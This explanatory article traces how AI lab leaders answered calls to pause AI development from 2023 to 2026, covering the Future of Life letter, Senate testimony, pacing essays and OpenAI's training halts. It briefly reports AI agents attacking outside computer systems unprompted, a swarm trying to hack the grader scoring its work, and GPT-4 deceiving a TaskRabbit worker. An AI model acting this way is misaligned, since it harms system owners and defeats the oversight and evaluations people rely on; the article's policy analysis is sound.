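# What AI lab leaders have said about calls to pause AI development

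## The calls for a pause and how the labs first answered

A few companies, known as frontier labs, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Since March 2023, campaigners, researchers and politicians have repeatedly asked them to stop, or at least slow down. In this debate, a pause means a halt in training AI models beyond a stated level of capability, either for a fixed time or until certain conditions are met. People could still use existing models. The executives who run the labs mostly declined in 2023, for very different reasons, but by 2026 some of them were proposing a slowdown of their own.

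### The letter of March 2023 and the later calls

The first call to reach a wide public was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The letter was dated 22 March, and OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its most capable language model, earlier that month. It called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and include every key actor. If the labs could not arrange that quickly, the letter asked governments to impose a moratorium. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, open to independent audit. Policymakers would meanwhile set up regulators, track large pools of computing power, write liability rules for harm caused by AI and fund safety research.

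The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, concedes that the work on this list would take longer than six months, but expresses the hope that a pause would build the political will for it. It also suggests using the amount of computation in a training run to measure whether a system is "more powerful", which the letter had not defined. How anyone would verify the pause remained unclear, as Kahn (2023) had pointed out in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* on the day the news broke.

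Kahn's list of signatories includes Musk, then chief executive of Tesla, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. The heads of two smaller AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, also signed. The letter eventually drew more than 31,000 signatures. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who ran the leading labs, did not sign. The drafters wrote "That point is now" in reply to a statement OpenAI had made in February. OpenAI had said that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced labs to limit how fast they increased computing power.

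Silicon Valley did not heed the earlier calls for a pause, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025). On 22 October 2025, the same institute launched a broader appeal. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among the signatories, along with Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former aide to Donald Trump.

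On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had safety rules in place. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, defines "superintelligence" more broadly than the 2025 statement does, including any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks. Offenders would face up to 20 years in prison. Congress has not passed the bill. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from Sanders's office, quotes the labs' own promises, including Anthropic's 2023 commitment to "pause the scaling" of its models if its safeguards failed to keep up with them.

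### Four different things to say yes or no to

A lab leader who rejects one kind of pause may accept another, though headlines tend to omit this difference. In May 2023, Altman rejected a pause of fixed length but said in the same answer that he expected OpenAI would one day have to stop because of something it had found.

In a unilateral pause, one company or country stops while its rivals continue. Musk said in December 2025 that he would "certainly slow down AI and robotics" if he could, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. He was running xAI at the time and could have slowed that company on his own, so he evidently wanted the whole field to slow down.

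In January 2026, Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he would support a conditional pause, in which his company would stop if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. A company that takes this position can still refuse to stop alone, and doesn't have to do anything until the condition is met.

Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed it in September 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) dismisses the pause that campaigners wanted in 2023 and states that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

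### The first answers

OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had no comment on the day the letter became news. Anthropic's spokesperson made no commitments, telling Kahn it was "helpful that people are beginning to debate different approaches" to safety.

Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent Alphabet, was the first head of a large AI developer to explain his position at any length. On the *Hard Fork* podcast of 31 March, the hosts asked why he could not just email his engineers and tell them to stop. "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" he replied, according to Mollman (2023) in *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development after experts warn*. Pichai liked the spirit of the letter and wanted regulation, but he saw no effective way to pause without governments. His objection works against a pause by Google alone, whereas the signatories had asked all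 the key actors to pause together, with governments as the fallback. It has more force as a practical complaint that nobody had told him how such a pause would be carried out.

Altman answered on 13 April, by video at an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He agreed that safety standards had to rise with capability, but said the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He was also irritated that an earlier draft had claimed OpenAI was training GPT-5. "We are not, and won't for some time," he said. Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says There’s No Chat GPT-5 to Worry About…Yet* also reported his admission that other work on GPT-4 continued. In late March, for example, the company had released a plug-in that let the model browse the web. Altman said such additions raised "all sorts of safety issues" that the drafters had left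 out. This criticism is fair, because a limit on training new models would not restrict the tools a company adds to an existing one.

On 16 May, Senator Josh Hawley asked Altman whether he would pause further development for six months or longer, according to the U.S. Senate's official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*. Altman said that OpenAI had waited more than six months after training GPT-4 before deploying it, that it was not training GPT-5, and that it had no plans to start in the next six months. He said the letter's "frame" was wrong and that what mattered was audits, safety standards that a model must pass before training, and red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. He was "not really sure what we do then" once a six-month pause ended. He did not want a "calendar-clock pause", but he allowed that OpenAI might some day encounter something it did not understand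 and have to stop, adding, "We don't see that yet."

Taken together, the two statements put OpenAI in an odd position. The signatories' six months would have run out in late September 2023. By Altman's account OpenAI would not begin training GPT-5 before about mid-November. So for the one model that everybody had in mind, the company's schedule already matched the central request. What Altman withheld was a commitment. OpenAI remained free to change its plans, no outsider could check them, and no rival had any reason to rely on them. The signatories had wanted exactly those things, and a private schedule supplies none of them. (He did ask the same senators for an agency that would license powerful models.)

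The senators showed little interest in pressing him for a pause. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, warned that "the world won't wait", and Cory Booker said, "Nobody's pausing." Even the witness who had signed the letter, the AI researcher Gary Marcus, agreed with Booker that a pause was unrealistic. He had signed it to draw attention to the problems, and said he had taken it "spiritually, not literally".

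Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, made a more radical case against the pause in an online discussion in April with the AI researcher Andrew Ng. VentureBeat reported that his first reaction to the letter was that it smacked of "a new wave of obscurantism". LeCun supported regulating products that reach the public but saw no point in regulating research and development, since less research would mean less of the knowledge that makes the technology safer. Unlike Pichai, whose worry would disappear if every rival stopped at once, LeCun thought the pause a bad idea even if everyone observed it. Altman, however, told the senators in May that a lab might one day create something dangerous during training itself, before any product existed, which complicates LeCun's distinction between research and products.

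Musk had signed the letter, but he launched his own AI company within the six months it asked for. On 16 June 2023, at a technology conference in France, he said he "didn’t think anyone would actually agree to the pause" and had signed to put his view on the record (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*). By 12 July he had unveiled the company, xAI, and two days later he described it as "definitely in competition" with OpenAI (McBride and Metz, 2023, *Elon Musk asks why there’s no ‘massive evidence of aliens’*). Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder, criticised this sequence of events (Fortune, 2023), though he had a competing start-up, Inflection AI. Musk did not break the letter's terms that summer, because they covered training models beyond GPT-4 and not founding a company. He did add a competitor to what he and the other signatories had called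 an "out-of-control race".

### Why the same leaders signed the extinction statement

On 30 May 2023, two weeks after the Senate hearing, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed a warning that sounds far more alarming than the March letter. The one-sentence statement, drafted by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other society-wide risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that executives from Microsoft and Google also signed and that leaders from Meta did not. Musk did not sign either.

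The difference is that signing this sentence did not commit them to a pause, a deadline or a policy. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, suspected that the leaders signed because the statement made the technology sound powerful and left their future options open. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, gave a more innocent reason for keeping it short, saying that people might object to small details in anything longer.

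Meyer's reading is a guess about motives, and the leaders' earlier statements make it partly unnecessary. Altman had never disputed the danger. In February 2023 he had written that OpenAI would operate as if the risks were existential, and Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* quoted that line alongside the first reactions to the March letter. He objected to the remedy the letter proposed, and the new statement proposed none. Both the cynical and the charitable accounts predict that the leaders would sign the new statement, so their signatures don't show which account is right. The signatures do rule out the explanation that the leaders refused in March because they thought the risk was imaginary.

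### Was 2023 too early?

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei gave a reason for the earlier refusal that Anthropic's spokesperson had not offered at the time. He wrote that a pause "made little sense back then" because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents in the world and were not capable of significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks. He compared studying their alignment (whether an AI system's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He called current models, by contrast, a gold mine, and thought an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

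The argument rests on three premises:

1. The main use of a pause is alignment research.
2. Researchers learn about alignment chiefly from models that display the failures they are worried about.
3. The models of 2023 were too weak to display them.

The argument also relies on an unstated premise that a pause has serious drawbacks or is hard to repeat. Otherwise an early pause would be unproductive but would not prevent a later one. LeCun had made a cruder version of the argument in April 2023, when he asked how anyone could design seatbelts for a car that did not exist.

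The premise about weak models is mostly plausible, though there was some evidence against it even then. The institute's staff cited OpenAI's own documentation of GPT-4, which described how testers could prompt the model to trick a worker on the job site TaskRabbit into solving a captcha, a test meant to keep machines out. This was deception of a sort, but a person had to set it up, and it fell far short of the autonomous misbehaviour that alarmed Amodei in 2026.

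The premise about alignment research is much weaker, because most of what the 2023 signatories proposed to do with the time was not alignment research. Regulators, auditing, liability law and the tracking of computing power all take years to set up, and work on them can start before any model is able to deceive. Hendrycks made much the same point when he released the extinction statement, saying it was "not too early to put guardrails in place and set up institutions". Amodei's own plan strengthens the reply, since he begins with outside evaluators working inside the labs, without whom nobody could verify that a company was keeping its commitments. He also says that some forms of coordination between labs will need government support, and he counts public deliberation among the benefits of more time. If the labs and legislators had begun this work in 2023, they would have had some of what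 a slowdown in 2026 requires.

Amodei could reply that building institutions did not require anyone to stop training models, and that governments had more than three years without a pause in which to do it. The institute's staff believed that a pause would supply the missing urgency and take competitive pressure off the labs. That can't be tested now, and the senators' reaction in May 2023 gives little reason for confidence. Rules written around GPT-4 might also have aged badly. His argument therefore counts against six months of alignment research on GPT-4, which was only part of what the signatories wanted. It gives no reason why outside evaluators could not have started work inside the labs in 2023.

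## The argument that pausing alone helps less careful rivals

Amodei's complaint about 2023 was one of timing. Pichai's question on *Hard Fork*, what it would mean for Google to stop if others carried on, applies in any year. Lab leaders have since turned it into a stronger claim, that a unilateral pause would leave the world less safe than no pause at all. The claim rests on four premises:

1. Rivals would continue while the pausing lab stood still.
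2. They would catch up before the pause had achieved its purpose.
3. They are less careful than the lab that paused, or would put the technology to worse use.
4. A lab that falls behind loses its influence over how safely others build AI.

If rivals would continue and catch up, a pause would achieve nothing. To conclude that it would do harm, someone must also claim that those rivals are less careful or that the lab that pauses would lose influence.

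### Rival companies and rival countries

Amodei made the argument most fully in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He thought stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable. If one company held back, he argued, others would build the technology nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would keep going. He saw a path only to a "slight moderation", in which democracies would deny autocracies advanced chips and use the resulting head start to build more carefully.

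When applied to companies, the argument is weakest in its assumption about who is careful. OpenAI and Anthropic cannot each be more careful than the other, so they cannot both be right to cite the other as the reason to keep going. Incidents in 2026 also cast doubt on how careful the labs are. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed hacks that their models carried out on their own initiative. Amodei wrote in September that every frontier company should act as if the worst of these, at OpenAI, had happened to it. Still, the argument requires only one capable and careless competitor, and a lab can always point to one.

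The premise that other companies would continue also looks less certain than it did in January. On 12 September 2026, Amodei, Musk, Altman and Hassabis all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). A leader can endorse a slowdown without slowing down, but one who has just heard three competitors agree with him can't assume that they would inevitably keep racing.

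With China, the worry is political rather than about carelessness. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and his first reason is that authoritarian states must not build AI first. That reason would hold even if Chinese engineers were very careful. His other two reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that it can be built safely, don't depend on rivals, so they would also count against a worldwide pause.

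Anthropic makes the same case in a paper on two scenarios for 2028. It argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and that their main task is to avoid squandering it by making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. OpenAI is milder in its statement of 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and notes that countries have a growing stake in the most capable systems. President Trump was the bluntest, refusing in September to start "putting on brakes" because the United States was "leading China by a lot", according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. That same week he had agreed with Xi Jinping to share information on the dangers of AI.

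The argument about China counts against a pause by all American labs together, but it doesn't settle whether a single company should stop. If Anthropic alone paused, OpenAI and Google would go on building in the United States, and the American lead over China would barely change. A chief executive who cites China when asked about stopping alone therefore hasn't answered the question.

### The race to the top

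Anthropic's reason for staying at the front is what Amodei calls a race to the top. He argues that a company that combines responsible practices with commercial success pressures competitors to adopt the same practices. Other labs can copy safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them, and detailed public analyses of risk help outsiders supervise the industry. Amodei denies that a race to the top means rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI.

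Recruitment is the mechanism Amodei describes most concretely. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

The premise about lost influence comes from the race to the top, which Amodei says works better for the leading company because it can pull others upward with more force. He adds in a footnote that it still works to some extent from behind, so a lab that paused would lose only part of its influence. It might even gain some. If job candidates reward responsible practices, and a pause is one, pausing should help a lab recruit. Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead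 for the sake of its mission. If that is right, the company has already accepted commercial setbacks several times without losing its influence.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, raises a more basic objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He argues that a company competing for first place to set an example also draws others into racing towards superintelligence. He considers the "top" that Anthropic is racing to "woefully inadequate", so he thinks the example doesn't justify the extra racing, especially when a lab could set much the same example from second place. He likes the recruiting mechanism but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to show they would fit in.

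Amodei concedes much of this. He writes that "being ahead also accelerates the field" and calls it a real tension. He and Mowshowitz disagree about whether good practices spread far enough to make up for the extra speed. Amodei offers little evidence beyond his experience with recruits and his own judgement that Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy. Settling the question would require an estimate of how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved without Anthropic. Neither has one, but the burden of proof falls more heavily on Anthropic because it uses the theory to justify building AI.

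### How much delay a lead allows

By September, Amodei wanted considerably more than a slight moderation of the pace. In a passage Berkowitz quotes, he wrote that pacing within democracies "will be limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian regimes. If the companies slowed by more than that, he argued, Chinese projects would pull ahead.

A little arithmetic makes the limit clearer. Suppose the leader is L months ahead, meaning that the rival needs L months to reach the leader's present level, and that both normally move at the same speed. The leader now slows to a fraction p of that speed while the rival carries on as before. Every month the gap shrinks by 1 − p months. After t months it is L − (1 − p)t, so the rival draws level when t = L/(1 − p). With a lead of eight months:

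| Leader's speed | Months until the rival draws level | Months of progress the leader makes | Months of progress it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop (p = 0) | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Half speed (p = 0.5) | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Three-quarter speed (p = 0.75) | 32 | 24 | 8 |

The last column is the same in every row because, whatever reduced speed a leader chooses, it has given up exactly its lead by the time the rival catches up. L is therefore also the longest the leader can postpone any capability without letting the rival get there first. For example, a dangerous capability might be eight months away at full speed, which is within the 6 to 12 months in which Amodei feared that a swarm of AI agents might become able to take over the internet. At half speed, the leader would reach it after 16 months, at the same time as the rival, which started eight months behind.

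How long a developer can slow down without losing its lead therefore depends on the size of that lead. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. By that estimate, the whole American industry could stop for about seven months before a Chinese lab caught up. That is shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei wanted, which helps to explain why his three-step plan also calls for coordination with China. The gaps between the leading American companies are probably smaller. A lab that is one month ahead of its nearest competitor can run at half speed for only two months before the competitor catches up.

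The model is crude, and some of what it leaves out favours slowing down. It assumes that the rival's speed doesn't depend on the leader's, but followers copy published methods and learn a lot from seeing what is possible. When the leader slows, they have less to copy. If the rival then drops to a fraction q of its old speed, it catches up after L/(q − p) months. If the leader is eight months ahead and slows to half speed, a rival that drops to three-quarters speed catches up after 32 months, instead of 16 at full speed. Amodei's admission that being ahead speeds up the field implies that q is below 1. He presents this as a drawback of leading, but it also means that a leader who slows down loses its lead more slowly than the model predicts.

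Export controls on chips could extend the time further, by holding back the rival or widening the lead before anyone slows down. In his November essay, Amodei asks Congress for three bills for this purpose. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei also thinks the American advantage is already large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building better ones, makes it riskier for a lab to give up its lead by pausing. Amodei dates a sharp acceleration from this cause to the summer of 2026. A lab's speed then depends on how good its current models are, so a rival that catches up may soon pull ahead. Epoch AI's average is also an unreliable guide to how long a rival would now take to close the gap, because it mostly reflects years when progress was slower.

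### Anthropic's revised promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safeguards to the capabilities of its models, contained the 2023 commitment to pause that Sanders's office quoted. That commitment applied regardless of what rivals did. In February 2026 the company replaced it with a weaker one that depends partly on where its competitors stand. Anthropic reasoned that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

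In November, Amodei restored something like the old promise in a parenthetical remark, writing that "we would stop" if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He did not make this conditional on what rivals did, which is odd if careless competitors would take Anthropic's place. The promise is consistent with the argument against pausing alone only if a careful developer would be no safer than a careless one in that situation. Anthropic would also decide when that situation had arrived.

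### OpenAI's halts in 2026

OpenAI tested the argument in practice after a series of incidents in which its AI agents attacked or probed outside computer systems without being told to. As Constantin reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026), the company paused some work on Astra, an unreleased model. It said on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, the level at which its own rules require the strictest safeguards.

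OpenAI took a larger step, which it disclosed on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It had halted reinforcement learning, a stage of training that improves a model's reasoning, on its newest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. Altman wrote that the entire field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News.

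OpenAI said its new monitoring used computing power equal to about 20% of what went into the work being monitored. Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs*, thought this might eventually push up prices. Altman said new models were still due soon and the halt would affect later releases. Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, explained for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that the halt came at an awkward moment. OpenAI's revenue had reached $6.7 billion in the second quarter, but its operating loss had widened to $12.3 billion, and investors were disappointed that it was growing so much more slowly than Anthropic.

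David Sacks, a former Trump official, nevertheless doubted that the labs were sincere. Late on 12 September, after the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed pacing, he dared the two companies to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that protect the companies asking for them. Sacks had spent the same day warning that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up, Berkowitz noted, so by Sacks's own argument the labs would have harmed the country by accepting the dare. The dare is a poor test of sincerity in any case, because a lab leader who believes that stopping alone helps careless rivals will refuse to stop alone and still want rules that bind everyone.

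Two days later, in what was effectively a reply, Altman wrote that OpenAI would welcome federal rules but did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to begin. *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company now writes a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are under control, before any training run that it expects to increase capability significantly. This can delay a run but does not limit how fast capabilities grow.

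By 26 September OpenAI had again halted training of its latest models. Condon reported that the company said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to "hit pause" in future. Training resumed on 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A separate Reuters report of 28 September, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, said that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. In November the company acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases, but it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, the same month.

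So a frontier lab can stop alone, at least briefly, and still be releasing frontier models two months later, which refutes the crudest version of the argument, that any halt would ruin a lab's business. The stoppages are much weaker evidence about a year-long pause. A full stop of two weeks would use up about a sixteenth of an eight-month lead, and OpenAI's August halt was only partial, since smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Rivals had little time to exploit either stoppage. Each was also tied to a list of security repairs that engineers could finish, whereas nobody knows how long it would take to solve alignment. It is also far easier for a company that loses $12.3 billion in a quarter to ask its investors to wait two weeks than two years.

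Outsiders can't readily check what the halts achieved. Liu quotes online commenters who pointed out that a halt for safety looks the same from outside as a training run that has gone badly. In October the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, Reuters reported.

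Short halts could still add up if OpenAI keeps making them, as it expects to. A lab that stopped for two weeks in every eight would move at three-quarters of its normal speed. On the simple model above, an eight-month lead over China would last 32 months, while a San Francisco competitor one month behind would catch up in four.

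## Leaders who would slow down if others did too

Since January 2026, several lab leaders have said they would welcome a slowdown if their rivals slowed at the same time. A lab that slows down alone can lose its lead within months, but it would keep its place if its rivals slowed too.

### What Hassabis and Amodei said at Davos

At the World Economic Forum in Davos that month, someone asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause in AI development if every company and country joined. He replied, "I think so," according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. On another panel, with Amodei, he said that a "slightly slower pace" might be good for society but would require coordination.

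Hassabis expected AI to match the full range of human abilities in five to ten years. Amodei thought one to two years was possible, but said he wished Hassabis's forecast were right. When the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, told him he could just slow down, Amodei answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace. He said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" with them, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. His solution was to stop selling them chips. He said this would leave a competition "between me and Demis, which I'm very confident that we can work out". A deal between the two would not have bound OpenAI, Meta or xAI, which he didn't mention.

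### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

Transformer wrote that the executives were trapped in a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) used the same label in July. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Hassabis's answer fits an assurance game, in which each side would cooperate if it were sure the other would too. The table scores each outcome for one lab from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

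| This lab | Its rival | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows | Slows | 3 | 4 |
| Races | Slows | 4 | 3 |
| Races | Races | 2 | 2 |
| Slows | Races | 1 | 1 |

If its rival slows down, a lab in an assurance game does best by slowing down too, whereas a lab in a prisoner's dilemma does best by racing ahead. In both games, a lab races if it expects its rival to race, so refusing to stop unilaterally doesn't show which game it is in.

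Suppose a lab thinks its rival will slow down with probability p. In the assurance game, slowing is worth 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p, so slowing is better when p is above one half. If being left behind were a disaster, worth −4 instead of 1, the lab would need to be about 86% sure that its rival would slow down.

A lab in an assurance game wants to slow down if its rivals do, so it will slow down once it can reliably verify that they have. Verification alone is not enough in a prisoner's dilemma, where a lab gains by racing even when it knows its rival has slowed. To deter it, someone would have to punish it for racing, or the rival would have to notice quickly and start racing again.

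The leaders describe an assurance game, in which each lab would prefer to stop if the others did. But their statements are weak evidence, because a lab that intended to cheat would also say it was willing to stop, since that might persuade others to stop first. Letting outsiders check whether a lab has stopped is better evidence, because an honest lab has much less to lose from it than a cheating one.

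### From the employees' letter to Amodei's essay

On 28 July 2026, employees of the competing labs published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. It warns that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The 1,171 signatories listed on its website asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier", but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

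Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei signed the statement, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement helped establish "common knowledge" of the possible need for coordination. Common knowledge is useful in itself in an assurance game, because each lab has to know that the others are willing. Axios reported that Altman said the next day that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development.

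OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further on 6 September, writing in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, and said OpenAI would unilaterally hold off on further scaling if necessary. In his view, the best reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI.

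Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* six days later. In January he had thought a substantial slowdown untenable, and he gave two reasons for changing his mind. One was that recursive self-improvement had accelerated AI development since the summer. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Individual agents sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed, and the swarm tried to hack the "grader" that scored its work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared what a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could do.

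Both reasons make a joint slowdown more valuable. In the assurance game, raising its value from 4 to 6 cuts the confidence that a lab needs in its rival from one half to one quarter. But neither reason answers Amodei's own objection at Davos, that nobody could enforce a deal. That job falls to his three-step plan:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier lab gives a team of outside assessors, such as the nonprofit METR, ongoing access like an employee's. They check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
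2. **Coordination among democracies.** Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei concedes that some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

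The steps don't have to happen strictly in order. Only the first was binding, and only on Anthropic, which committed to it at once and called on governments to require the same of other labs. That commitment requires Anthropic to let outsiders watch how it trains its models, but doesn't require it to train them more slowly. It should make rivals more confident about Anthropic, though Anthropic learns nothing about them from it.

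### What the other leaders endorsed

The same day, Altman and Musk backed Amodei's call to slow AI development, Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. Hassabis also supported a slower pace, which brought the number of leading labs in favor to four. Berkowitz described their new stance as putting safety before growth, "even at a cost". Their agreement leaves open how much to slow down, when to start and who would check that labs comply. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called the agreement a rare moment but noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

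Amodei and Altman both distinguished slowing down from stopping. Amodei ruled out a halt to training in the essay. Altman drew the distinction in a 30 November statement with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, in which OpenAI calls its belief in human empowerment and control "both the reason to keep building AI and the reason to place limits".

Governments have adopted little of the plan. At the end of September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. Its subjects are closer to the common standards in Amodei's second step than to that step's limits on speed. The third step has fared worse. Trump made an information-sharing agreement with Xi Jinping in September, but by 2 October he was rejecting calls to work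 with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

Amodei's September plan gave no measure of progress that labs could use to set a limit. Pachocki (2026) suggested one on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next fragment of a text. It assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. Its loss is the average of −ln p over a test text, where p is the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next. Its perplexity is e raised to the power of its loss. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments.

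OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), loss on this code fell from about 0.99 with GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began solving open problems in mathematics. If the loss uses natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. That looks like a modest change for such a large gain in ability, which suggests that anyone setting a limit would have to set it precisely.

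Pachocki wants labs to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and to promise not to cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a particular milestone. That condition could soon matter. In September he had written that OpenAI could rely less and less on its main monitoring method, reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

Altman and Brockman turned this into two principles on 30 November: there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and labs should pass each threshold only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Altman and Brockman also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than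 surrender human control. Stephen Downes, who writes about education technology, read OpenAI's statement as a fancy "way of saying there are no limits". His criticism is fair about a threshold with no number attached, but it is too harsh on the principle, since a threshold that no lab may pass without adequate safeguards would be a real limit.

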